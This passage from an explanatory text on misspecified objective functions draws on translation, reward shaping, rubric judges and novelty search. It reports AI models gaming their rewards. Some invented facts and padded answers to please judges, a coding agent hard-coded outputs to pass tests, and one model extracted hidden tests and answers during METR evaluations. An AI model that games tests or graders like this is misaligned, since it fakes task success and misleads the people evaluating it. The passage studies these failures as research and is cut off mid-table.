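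Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model judged whether each criterion was met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three much stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of each.

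Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake, about a third of all cases, was to give credit for a criterion that asks for two things when the answer contained only one.

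Results on a separate medical benchmark were similar. The model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. Strong models rated the model trained with the strong judge above the untrained one when they applied the rubric, but below it when they compared the answers without a rubric. Training had made the answers more complete, which is mostly what the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. If the rubric leaves out something that matters, the function will be misspecified even when the judge applies the rubric almost perfectly. All of these judges are language models, though, and the panel's members agree with human graders only about as well as human graders agree with one another.

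In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline with an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GPT-4o-mini as the judge because their stronger judge costs about 20 times as much and they could afford it only for occasional checks. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score for the model peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, although the training reward averaged 95% over the last 200 steps. When they left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones every time, the score still fell, but only to about 53%.

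Optimising an inaccurate score doesn't always make the result worse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against reward models of limited accuracy and measured true quality with two much more accurate ones. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. But quality levelled off, never falling more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, and quality fell further in a trial run with a weaker penalty.

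However, average quality hides some odd behaviour. Neither of the reward models used in training could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and the models trained on it invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in at least 97% of tests. The other gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Models trained on it left 67% or 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, and typically explained how to look up the answer. Both reward models had learned from the same data and were almost equally accurate, so a designer couldn't have used their accuracy to predict which behaviour each would produce.

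### Coding agents and the tests they have to pass

Cases like GenProg's empty list still occur. Developers now ask language-model agents to write whole programs and often judge the result by whether it passes a set of tests, because there is too much code to read. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

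Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the right output for each test input. Giving agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap, which grew in several settings.

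Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too broad. An agent can honestly build two features that don't work together, as human programmers often do. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, which is easier to explain by skill than by honesty. The cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether the program is finished, because the visible score is close to perfect either way.

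Passing tests without doing the task also distorts measurements of what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

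| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model the same credit for finding an answer as for working it out. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated avoids both errors but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgement that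 the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks on the long-term trend and on other test results from OpenAI.

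## Telling a failed search from a wrong function

When a search returns a candidate that misses the goal, the designer must decide whether to improve the search or change the function. The candidate alone doesn't show which one caused the failure. For example, a robot may fail to leave a maze because the search didn't find a way around a wall, or because the function gave its highest score to the wrong corner.

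If a search returns candidate $r$ and the designer knows of another candidate, $k$, that achieves the goal, the designer can compare their scores, $f(r)$ and $f(k)$, where higher is better. If $f(k) > f(r)$, the search failed, because it missed a better-scoring candidate. If $f(k) \le f(r)$ and $r$ misses the goal, the function is wrong, because it scores a failure at least as high as a success. Machine translation researchers call the first fault a "search error" and the second a "model error", as the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains.

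On the walled grid, hill climbing on city-block distance returns the starting cell, which scores 2. Lower is better and the exit scores 0, so the search failed. If the score is the row number instead, a search can return the corner (1,5), which scores 5. The exit also scores 5, so the function is wrong because it doesn't distinguish the exit from the corner.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, give a less artificial example of a wrong function. They had language models solve problems step by step with beam search, which repeatedly extends each partial solution in several ways and keeps the few that score best. The number kept is the beam width. The score was the model's confidence, meaning how probable it rated the text. In a case study on school biology, they looked at 25 cases in which a single solution generated without selection was right and beam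 search with a width of 4 was wrong. The wrong solution consistently had the higher score. In one case it scored −2.84, and the right one scored −6.71.

The same case shows that the verdict can depend on which good candidate one has. During the beam search, a different path to the right answer scored −3.050 at the second step and lost to a wrong path that scored −3.041. So a low score for one good candidate doesn't prove that all good candidates score badly. Nor does a high score for $k$ prove that the function is right, since a third candidate that misses the goal might score higher than both. To be sure about the function, one needs its best-scoring candidate, which usually can't be found.

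The known candidate must also be one the search could have returned. Steering a simulated robot to the exit by remote control and scoring its final position would confirm that distance gives the exit the best score, but not that any list of 16 weights can drive the robot there. If none can, a better search won't help either.

### Comparing guided search with random draws

A search can fail because the objective function misleads it or gives it no information. Malan and Engelbrecht's survey distinguishes how much information a landscape contains from whether that information guides the search towards better solutions. To identify the problem, one can compare the guided search with random sampling, using the same number of evaluations for each. If the guided search finds the best candidate less often than random sampling does, the function is misleading it. If it finds the best candidate equally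 often, the function is giving it no useful information.

Three functions on 20-bit strings show the difference. The best string for each is all ones, and hill climbing restarts from a new random string whenever it gets stuck. The table gives the average number of evaluations needed to find the best string.

| Score | Hill climbing with restarts | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones | about 200 | about 1 million |
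| 1 for all ones, otherwise 0 | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| The 20-bit trap | about 11 million | about 1 million |

On the trap, a climb takes about 220 evaluations, because a random string has ten 1s on average and the climber scores all 20 neighbours before removing each 1 and again before it stops. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 starting points lead to the best string, so finding it takes about 50,000 climbs. On the flat function, each climb scores the starting string and its 20 neighbours and then stops, which works as well as drawing 21 strings at random.

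Real searches need a more careful comparison, because a search can also do worse than random draws if its moves keep it in one small region. A fairer control keeps the same population, mutations and number of evaluations, but picks the parents at random, so that only the influence of the score is missing. The comparison also gives no answer if neither method ever succeeds. (Random search was one of the four methods that Sipper and colleagues ran on their mazes.)

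Dalal and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 5,975 questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers for a single solution with no selection, and for beam search of width 4 using two scores. The trained scorer is a separate model that estimates whether each step is correct.

| Model | No selection | Beam search, model's own confidence | Beam search, trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
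| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 51.2 |

The trained scorer helped all three models. Confidence gave Qwen no useful guidance. It seems to have misled Llama and Mistral, but the evidence is weak because both drops could be chance, with standard errors at width 4 of 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral.

The researchers attribute the drops to random error in the scores, because when there are many wrong steps, one of them will probably get a high score by chance. Random error can't be the whole explanation. In their model, the error is equally large for right and wrong steps, and right steps score higher on average. A right step is therefore more likely to get the highest score than any particular wrong one, so choosing by score is never worse than choosing at random. If the drops are real, some wrong steps must consistently get scores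 that are too high, or scores must vary more for wrong steps, as in Yano and colleagues' account of best-of-N.

These results also show why the comparison of $f(k)$ and $f(r)$ has to come first. A misspecified function, like a deceptive one, can make a guided search do worse than random draws. In the biology cases, the wrong solutions outscored the right ones, so a search better at finding high scores would not have helped.

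### The translation network that preferred to say nothing

The clearest measured case of one fault hiding the other comes from machine translation in 2019. Like a language model, a translation network of that period gave every possible next token a probability, including a marker that ends the translation. The score of a translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ was its log-probability,

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{j}\log P(y_j\mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},x),$$

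where $y_j$ is the token at position $j$. Programs looked for the best-scoring translation with beam search. Researchers already knew that translations got worse if the beam was too wide, and called this the "beam search curse".

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search guaranteed to find the best-scoring translation. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation's score can only fall as it grows. Their program starts with beam search's score and abandons every partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far. The search is too slow for everyday use, but they completed it for all 2,169 sentences of an English-German test set. In the table, BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and greedy search is beam search with a width of 1.

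| Search | BLEU | Best-scoring translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For about half of the sentences, the best-scoring translation was the empty one, which consists only of the end marker. This can happen if, for example, the network assigns a probability of 0.0001 to ending immediately and 0.6 to each token of a good translation. A good translation of ten tokens then has a probability of about 0.006, which is higher than that of the empty one, but a good translation of 20 tokens has a probability of about 0.00004, which is lower. In the experiment, the best-scoring translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

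Beam search avoided the empty translation by discarding it early. At the beginning, many partial translations are more probable than the empty one, so it drops out of the ten that the program keeps. By the time the others have become less probable than it, the program can't return to it.

Beam search missed 57.7% of the best-scoring translations. A wider beam found more of them but lowered BLEU, because its output was too short, and exact search made the system useless. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors". While the search was poor, the translations were usable, so there was no failure to explain. Once exact search returned an empty translation, the one from beam search could serve as the known good candidate. The function scored it below the empty translation, which showed that the function was wrong.

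The search was also at fault. Beam search missed the best-scoring translation for 57.7% of sentences. For 51.8% of sentences, the best-scoring translation was empty, and beam search never returned an empty translation. For the other 5.9%, the best-scoring translation contained words and beam search still missed it.

Excluding the empty translation did not repair the function. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were only slightly longer than that. Dividing the score by the translation's length worked much better. On the 48% of sentences where they could run this experiment, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. They think the network's underlying fault remains, but its effect on BLEU is small after this change, at least on sentences where exact search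 can finish within a day.

### The same fault in later models

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the problem is returning the single most probable translation, and not necessarily the network. Translations they drew at random according to the network's probabilities resembled human ones reasonably well in length and wording, and were rarely empty. Probability is spread over so many acceptable translations that even the most probable one has a tiny share. A network can therefore describe translations fairly accurately and still be a poor objective function. They recommend drawing many translations and choosing the one that is on average most similar to the others, which performed about as well as beam search. An empty translation would score badly under this rule because it has nothing in common with the others.

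If the fault comes from having many acceptable answers, it should disappear on tasks that have few. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) tested this with the same kind of network on translation and on grammar correction, which has fewer acceptable answers. In grammar correction, beams wider than 10 always found the best-scoring output, and that output was adequate. In translation, a beam of 500 still missed the best-scoring output for more than 20% of sentences.

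*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that the fault can also survive perfect training. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is one of ten useless texts instead of a good abstract. A perfectly trained network gives each good abstract a probability below $10^{-30}$ and each useless text a probability of $10^{-13}$. The useless texts therefore score highest, although random sampling would produce one only once in a trillion draws.

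Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on larger models. For LLaMA-7B, a general language model, the best-scoring answer was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions, this happened for 16% and 7.7% of prompts. The further training evidently made empty answers less common, but some of the other best-scoring answers were bad in new ways. Alpaca's was a placeholder for "no output" on 46 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

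Results from beam search alone are more mixed. *Salute the Classic* (2024), which trained Llama 2 models to translate German into English, suggests that the old problem may not apply to large language models. But in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), a beam of 10 made the model Command R more likely to answer in the wrong language. When it had to reply in a non-Indo-European language other than the prompt's, it used the right one in 65.6% of replies, down from 73.9% with greedy search. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that a wider beam improved translation from English into only about half of 124 languages. Even good results from a narrow beam can't show that the score is sound, because the beam may be missing the bad outputs, as it did in 2019.

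### When there is no known solution

Translation suits this test unusually well because its test sets include human translations, but someone evolving the first controller for a hard maze has no solution to score. The usual measures of deception have the same problem. Malan and Engelbrecht list four, including fitness-distance correlation, and all of them require knowing the best candidate. They suggest using the best candidate from a random sample instead, but acknowledge that the result then measures how easily a search can improve its score rather than deception.

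Another option is to test the function on a version of the problem small enough to solve. This can give false reassurance, because a function may be right on small problems and wrong on large ones. In the example with a probability of 0.6 per token, the score ranks a good translation above the empty one at 10 tokens but not at 20, so testing only short sentences would not reveal the fault.

A repaired function also needs to be tested by something other than the measure used to repair it. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) trained language models so that the probabilities of their translations agreed more closely with the scores of a separate quality model. Training used only about 2,000 sentences per language and improved the translations on several automatic measures. But the quality model is a proxy too, and Wu and colleagues warn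 that choosing translations by such a model can raise its score without making them better. They therefore also had people judge the translations, and these judgements showed an improvement.

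## Adding guidance without moving the best point

An objective function can rank the goal correctly but give the search too little direction, as with a maze score of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. The designer can then add rewards for progress, but the search will optimise the original score plus these rewards, and the candidate with the best total may not have the best original score.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

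In reinforcement learning, a learner (or "agent") moves from one state to the next and receives a reward after each step. It looks for the policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that collects the most reward overall. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide the agent.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An agent that keeps falling over rarely reaches a distant goal by chance, so a reward for arriving gives it little to learn from. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) recounts that when the agent was also rewarded for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect those rewards indefinitely.

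Suppose a bicycle earns one point for every metre it moves closer to a goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points and ends the ride. Each lap of a circle ten metres across takes the bicycle about ten metres closer and then back again, earning about ten points. After 100 laps it has about as many points as the direct ride would have earned, and it can keep circling to earn more.

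*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the similar example of a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Giving each bonus only once prevents the repetition. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which routes the learner takes. For example, a large bonus for reaching a landmark can make a detour worthwhile.

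### Rewards that cancel over a loop

The bicycle would have gained nothing by circling if riding away from the goal had cost as much as riding towards it earned. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a general method in 1999, called potential-based shaping. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, restates it. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually higher for states that look closer to the goal. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the additional reward

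$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, comes from the original task. It makes a reward received after $t$ steps count only $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one.

Over an episode that passes through states $s_0, s_1,\dots,s_T$, the additional rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

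The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$ and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ cancels. The terms for all the other middle states cancel in the same way, leaving only the terms for the first and last states.

The designer also sets the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. The sum is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the episode began, not the route. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy with shaping is also the best without it. If an episode never ends, the result is the same because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This holds even if the designer's potentials are completely wrong. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of additional reward guarantees the same best policy without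 further knowledge of the environment, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar note in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026).

In the small walled grid, let the potential be minus the city-block distance to the exit, and let $\gamma=1$. The bonus for each step is then the distance before the step minus the distance after it. The table compares this with a bicycle-style bonus that rewards progress but does not penalise moving away.

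| Step to | (2,3) | (1,3) | (1,4) | (1,5) | (2,5) | (3,5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based reward | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Bonus for progress only | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |

With the potential-based reward, the robot earns 2 in total on any route to the exit, however long, and 0 on any loop. With the progress bonus, it earns 1 each time it steps from (3,3) to (2,3) and back. If it does this for 300 moves, it collects 150 points, compared with the 4 it would earn on the way to the exit.

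### A correct total can still mislead at each step

The first two steps of the correct route each earn −1. With shaping, the exit is still the best destination, but the reward misleads a robot at the start in the same way as city-block distance alone would. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner will find that policy any sooner.

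Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial Q-values. Given the same experience, the two learners make the same updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state. So the potential works as a first guess, which the learner has to correct if it is wrong.

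In the grid, each action at the start has an initial estimate of −2. Trying left, right or down once lowers that action's estimate towards −3, the initial value of the neighbouring cells. If pushing up against the wall leaves the robot where it is, the estimate for up stays at −2. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate will then push against the wall forever, much as hill climbing stops there. It has to try apparently worse actions at random to get out.

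If the potential is minus the remaining path length, every step of the route earns +1, which guides the learner perfectly. But as with the original score, only someone who has already solved the maze can supply this potential.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared such potentials in mazes of 9 by 9 cells. In one task, a wall with a single gap separated the agent from the exit. In the other, the barrier was lava, and stepping into it ended the episode with no reward. The agent saw only the 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells around it and had no memory, although the program computed the shaping rewards from the whole map. They ran PPO, a standard algorithm, ten times for each setting. The table gives the average percentage of test mazes the agent solved after training.

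| Additional reward | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96 | 76 | 71 |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 97 | 93 | 61 | 71 |
| Potential from shortest path | 98 | 68 | 93 | 89 |
| Bonus for progress only | 0 | – | 0 | – |

None of the 20 runs with the progress bonus learned the task, and nearly all of their test episodes ended in loops. In the lava mazes, where agents without shaping mostly failed because they didn't find the gap, the shortest-path potential sped up learning. Straight-line distance made no detectable difference there, and it slowed learning in the wall mazes with the small view.

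Straight-line distance also more than doubled the share of early training episodes that ended in lava, from 23% to 53% with the larger view. The rule that makes the shaping total independent of the route probably caused this. Potentials were zero in the states that ended an episode and negative everywhere else. Halfway to the exit, a step into lava raised the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earned +0.5 at once, whereas the best step towards the exit earned about +0.12. Walking to the exit would have earned the same total shaping reward plus the real reward, so stepping into lava was never the best policy, but an agent early in training had not yet learned this.

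The 68% in the table comes from three runs that never learned, although their potential followed the shortest path. These agents went round in loops until time ran out. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a negative potential, even standing still earns a small positive reward at each step. Discounting cancels these rewards in the theorem's total, but the researchers suspected that they had still misled the agents. When they added a constant to the potential so that standing still was penalised, two of ten runs still failed, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation. The study covers two small tasks and one configuration of PPO, so it shows that training can fail even when the guarantee is correct, but not how often this happens.

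On a much more complicated task, controlling a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but the designer didn't have to choose their size as carefully.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change during training without breaking the guarantee. When the learner leaves a state, the program has to subtract the same value that it added when the learner arrived there. The values in the middle of an episode then still cancel, although a single loop may no longer earn exactly 0. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that the guarantee does not cover bonuses that change arbitrarily over time. Many current methods revise their guidance as the learner improves. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*,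 compares twelve families of these adaptive methods and examines when the guarantees still hold.

Potential-based shaping adds no guidance to a search that scores each run only by its total reward, as Lehman and Stanley's evolutionary search does. With $\gamma=1$, the shaping rewards of a robot that runs out of time add up to its starting distance minus its final distance. This total ranks robots in the same order as their original fitness, which is 300 minus the final distance. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every run would give all robots the same total, which would provide no guidance.

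### Keeping the second score separate

In their editorial, Sipper, Urbanowicz and Moore suggested combining a robot's distance to the exit with its distance from the start. Combining the two into one number can go wrong, as the small grid shows. The third row of this table is the distance from the start minus the distance to the exit, both measured in city blocks.

| Cell | (3,3) | (2,3) | (1,3) | (1,4) | (1,5) | (2,5) | (3,5) |
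|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to exit (lower is better) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance from start (higher is better) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Combined score (higher is better) | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The combined score no longer gets worse along the route, so a search that accepts equal scores can get round the wall. But all five cells in the top row now score 2, the highest possible score, so a search could stop in the corner instead of at the exit. If distance from the start counts double, the corner scores 6 and the exit only 4, so the extra guidance has moved the best point away from the exit.

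*Reducing Local Optima in Single-Objective Problems by Multi-objectivization* (Knowles, Watson and Corne, 2001) proposed turning a problem with one score into one with several separate scores. One candidate "dominates" another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, or trade-off front.

In the grid, (2,3) is worse than the start on distance to the exit but better on distance from the start, so neither cell dominates the other. A search that keeps each candidate until it finds another that dominates it can therefore keep (2,3), then (1,3), and continue round the wall. No cell can dominate the exit, because no other cell is at distance 0 from it. The front also contains both top corners and the cells next to the exit, but the designer can pick out the exit afterwards by its original score.

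Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?*, give Knowles and colleagues' condition for using this method, which is that the original best candidate must be on the new front and the front must not be too large. The first requirement is always met if the original score remains one of the scores and has a single best candidate. The second becomes harder to meet as the number of scores grows. If scores are random and independent, the chance that one of two candidates dominates the other is one in two with two scores, but one in 512 with ten. A search that relies on dominance then has almost no basis for preferring one candidate to another.

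An extra score may not help even when the front is small and includes the right candidate. Brockhoff and colleagues proved this with strings of $n$ bits. The strings that start with ones and end with zeros, such as 1000… and 1100…, form a flat ridge where every string scores $n+1$. The best string, all ones, is at the far end of the ridge and scores $n+2$. Every other string scores its number of zeros, which leads the search towards all zeros and so to the near end of the ridge.

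A search that accepts equal scores wanders back and forth along the ridge and needs on the order of $n^2$ accepted moves to cross it. Each move takes about $n$ attempts because one particular bit has to flip, so the expected time grows as $n^3$. Brockhoff and colleagues added a second score and used a search that keeps the non-dominated strings. When the second score is the number of ones, each step along the ridge towards the best string is an improvement, and the expected time grows no faster than $n^2\log n$. If it is the number of zeros instead, each such step makes the string worse, so the search returns to 1000… and has to flip all the remaining bits at once, which takes exponential time, as in the trap function.

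The best string is on the front in both cases. When the score is the number of zeros, the front still has only three strings (the paper gives two, but no string dominates 1000…). A designer could therefore check both parts of the condition and still choose the score that makes the problem practically unsolvable.

Two hard scores can also be easier to optimise together than separately. Brockhoff and colleagues combined the function with its mirror image, in which ones and zeros change places. Optimising either one alone takes time of order $n^3$, but a search using both finds the best strings for both in time of order at most $n^2\log n$. Strings on the first ridge all tie on the first score, but their second score is the number of ones they contain, which rises along the ridge. On the other ridge, the two scores swap roles.

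These results concern artificial functions, but there is some evidence from more practical problems. *Helper-objectives* (2004) added further scores to a standard genetic algorithm for scheduling jobs on machines and for finding short round trips between cities. The algorithm's average performance improved significantly on both. The added scores steered the search towards solutions with good building blocks and helped it escape local optima, so designing them required some knowledge of what a good building block might be.

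### Starting with an easier task

A designer can also leave the score alone and make the task easier at first. Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997) evolved neural networks to catch moving prey this way in *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior*. A general strategy was too difficult to evolve directly, and evolution tends to settle on mechanical habits in such tasks, like moving back and forth. They began with a simpler version of the task and made it harder in stages, which produced more effective and general behaviour than starting with the full task. The last stage is the full task with its original score, so the earlier stages don't change which candidate is best.

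In the small grid, a good sequence of starting points can save many attempts. Suppose a robot guesses six moves at random from the start and learns only whether it reached the exit. Two of the 4,096 possible sequences of moves succeed, one on each side of the wall, so it needs 2,048 attempts on average. Now suppose it begins at (2,5), beside the exit, and its starting point moves back one cell along the route each time it succeeds. It has to guess only one new move per stage, which takes four attempts on average, or 24 for all six stages.

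But somebody has to know the route to place the robot along it, and the same knowledge is needed to calculate the remaining path length. A sequence of training stages designed without this knowledge may teach the wrong thing. If the first stage removes the wall, the robot learns to go straight up. When the wall returns, the robot is stuck again and first has to unlearn that habit.

Prakash and Buvanesh's language model had this trouble when its practice puzzles were too easy. Mixing puzzles of all sizes avoided it, so the designer has to know less. The designer still needs a way to make easier versions of the task, which is simple for a puzzle with adjustable size but not for an open problem in mathematics.

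### Rewarding steps or final answers

Language models can be trained to reason with outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer, or process rewards, which score the individual steps. An outcome reward is easy to specify if a program can check the answer, but it gives no signal when all the sampled answers are wrong. A process reward can give credit for a good start. Since no simple program can judge most reasoning steps, the reward usually comes from a second neural network, called a process reward model.

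Adding up step scores causes the same problem as in the bicycle example. Suppose each step that the process reward model considers correct earns 1 point and the right final answer earns another. A sound five-step solution gets 6 points, but 20 trivially true statements that don't help solve the problem get 20 points. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns of the same effect in other reinforcement learning tasks, where bonuses for each step can favour longer episodes or delay their end.

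DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied on outcome rewards for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. It had already preferred rule-based rewards for its previous model because it considered them resistant to manipulation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes checking mathematical answers against fixed rules and running programs on test cases.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why DeepSeek abandoned process rewards early in the R1 project. It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The developers also thought that a learned reward model would need retraining and that using one to reward the process "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the model being trained finds ways to score highly without reasoning well.

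The first two reasons concern the difficulty of getting useful guidance, and the third concerns moving the best point. "Inevitably" is too strong, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that a better judge greatly reduced such exploitation, at least for rubrics that grade finished answers. DeepSeek's reasons explain one team's decision and are not a controlled comparison of the two kinds of reward.

DeepSeek did use a learned reward model for helpfulness, which no fixed rule can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model being trained exploited this reward too, and that its performance on complex reasoning can suffer when its answers diverge from what people want.

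Potential-based shaping could in principle remove the incentive to pad an answer. The potential would be the estimated chance of reaching a right answer, set to zero once the answer is finished, and each step's reward would be the change in potential. A step that leaves the estimate unchanged would get no reward, and errors in the estimates would not affect which answers have the highest total reward. Those errors could still mislead the model during training, as in the lava example. Good estimates are also hardest to get where the model most needs them, as Prakash and Buvanesh found on the puzzles their model never solved.

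Step scores have done better when they only help to choose among a model's outputs, as in Dalal and colleagues' beam search with a trained scorer. The models weren't trained on those scores, so they couldn't learn to exploit them, although a wide enough search can still find outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

A designer can also use guidance for a while and then remove it. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with an invented programming language, training failed with only pass/fail rewards and with only partial credit for passing some of the tests, but it worked when it started with partial credit and then switched to pass/fail. Partial credit only had to make correct programs likely enough for a few to appear, and after the switch it no longer affected which programs scored best.

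## Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Shaping rewards, extra scores and training in stages all require some idea of which half-finished solutions lead to the goal. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, is for cases where nobody has such an idea. It favours candidates that do something earlier candidates haven't done, and doesn't measure how close they are to the goal.

### How the search works

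The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For the maze robots, it is the position where the robot stopped, so two controllers that drive into the same corner count as the same, even if their networks are very different. The program also keeps an archive of earlier candidates' descriptors.

A candidate's novelty is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the current population and the archive together:

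$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest neighbour of $x$. Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours and measured the squared straight-line distance between stopping points. A candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive. The rest is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with $\rho$ in place of fitness. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the exit, because it has to know when to stop, but the result has no influence on which robots reproduce.

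Suppose five robots have finished their runs in the small walled grid, and the archive is still empty. The table uses two neighbours and city-block distance.

| Robot | Stops at | Distances to its two nearest neighbours | Novelty | Distance to exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3,3) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | (3,3) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | (2,3) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | (3,2) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 |
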